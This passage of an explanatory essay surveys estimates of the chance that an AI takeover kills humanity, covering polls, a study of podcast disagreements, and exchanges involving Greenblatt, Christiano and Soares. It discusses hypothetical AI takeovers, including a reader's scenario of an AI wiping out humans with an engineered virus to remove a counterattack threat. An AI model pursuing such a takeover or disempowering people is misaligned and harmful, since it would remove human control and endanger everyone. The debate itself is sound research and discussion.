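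Estimates in an older list in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* already ranged from 2% for Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky, with the average person working on AI alignment at about 30%.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll from the end of 2025, used a third starting point. Respondents estimated what would happen if someone built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work. The median of 12 answers was a 15% chance of mass death. One respondent gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it. If mass death could come only from AIs taking control, these figures imply that losing control would have about a 20% chance of leading to mass death. Another person could give the same 15% for mass death but 0% for disempowerment without it.

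About 80% of the 21 people who answered a separate question in the poll did not count disempowerment as "doom". Anyone who does count it would give a much higher P(doom), even if they expected the same number of deaths.

### Why the estimates differ

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82% contradicted each other. The guests disagreed mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, and much less about values or present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

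The guests were discussing the danger as a whole, but estimates that assume a takeover differ for similar reasons. They differ mostly because researchers disagree about how likely the AI would be to have any reason to spare people.

Estimates also depend on how violent the takeover would be. Greenblatt puts the chance that the takeover itself would kill everyone at only 5%. One of his readers thought it was by far the most plausible route to extinction, because a slightly superhuman AI would still be vulnerable to a counterattack and could remove that threat with an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people early could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still building power. The reader had already pointed out that people who stage coups need subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not. If this reader is right, the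 chance of extinction could be high even if the AI would have spared people once it was safe.

Some of the spread also comes from how people define death. Greenblatt says that counting uploads made without informed consent as deaths would not change his numbers much, because he expects that an AI that wanted to respect people's wishes would keep their bodies alive. Another reader thought an AI would be more likely to upload people or store them, so whether this counted as death mattered a great deal to them. This reader thought the chance of saving people from something like death should be put at no more than about 25% for caring and 50% for trade, and would personally go much lower on both.

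Better evidence about how AIs form their goals could narrow the disagreement over whether an AI would care about humans. It would do little to settle whether distant aliens would trade with an AI to keep humans alive, and Greenblatt relies more on trade than on the AI caring.

### Does it matter which estimate is right?

Greenblatt says that most decisions shouldn't depend much on whether an AI takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing human extinction, because humans would lose control of their future in either case. Christiano likewise considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

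This is convincing for someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, the overall chance of extinction is 5% on Greenblatt's estimate and 18% if a takeover would kill everyone 90% of the time. Few people would accept either risk. But if the chance of a takeover is only 2%, those figures fall to 0.5% and 1.8%. In the poll on AGI, the median respondent thought it was unacceptable to develop AGI once the chance of doom reached 1%, though at most seven people answered that question. Someone who used that limit and counted only extinction as doom would accept a 0.5% risk but reject a 1.8% risk.

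The answer could also matter to people thinking mainly about their own lives. In the 2023 exchange over Soares's post, Christiano said that a 50% chance of death was practically as alarming as 95%. Another participant disagreed, arguing that if an AI that spared people also gave them long and happy lives, a 50% chance of surviving a takeover might not seem so bad to someone who would otherwise die of old age. A 10% chance would be five times worse. Christiano replied that survival would not necessarily be pleasant, since an AI might have other goals for people that mattered more to it than their happiness.

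People who warn the public need to give an accurate probability even if it changes no decision. A critic of Soares in the 2023 discussion agreed with Christiano that near-certain death was the wrong forecast, and compared making it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human. Soares cares most about the distant universe, but most people care more about their own survival, so a forecast of certain death would help persuade them to do what he already wants for other reasons. The critic thought this convenience was a reason to check the claim as carefully as an inconvenient one.

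Soares replied that he wasn't misleading anyone, because every plausible future he could see for humanity involved what he would squarely call death. He also doubted that people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their families. He said that with new audiences he usually hoped only to persuade them that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 20 years was more than 5%. His first reply answers the charge of dishonesty well, since he believes what he says. It doesn't answer the charge of overconfidence, and he admitted that he hadn't thought much about the exotic ways people might survive.

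Overstating the danger may also make it harder to persuade people. Christiano argued that raising the estimated chance of death after a takeover from 50% to 100% adds little to the case for preventing one, but draws its supporters into arguments where they look unreasonable. Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* was annoyed that people in the same movement kept predicting with more than 90% confidence that everyone would die. The commenter felt obliged to publicly reject such statements and distance themselves from the people making them, which would be bad for both sides. Someone replied that allies should say where they disagree. The commenter was willing to work with people whose reasoning seemed mistaken, as long as their strategy didn't depend on the mistake. For instance, religious people could sign a statement about the dangers of AI if they didn't argue that AI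 safety mattered because of God.
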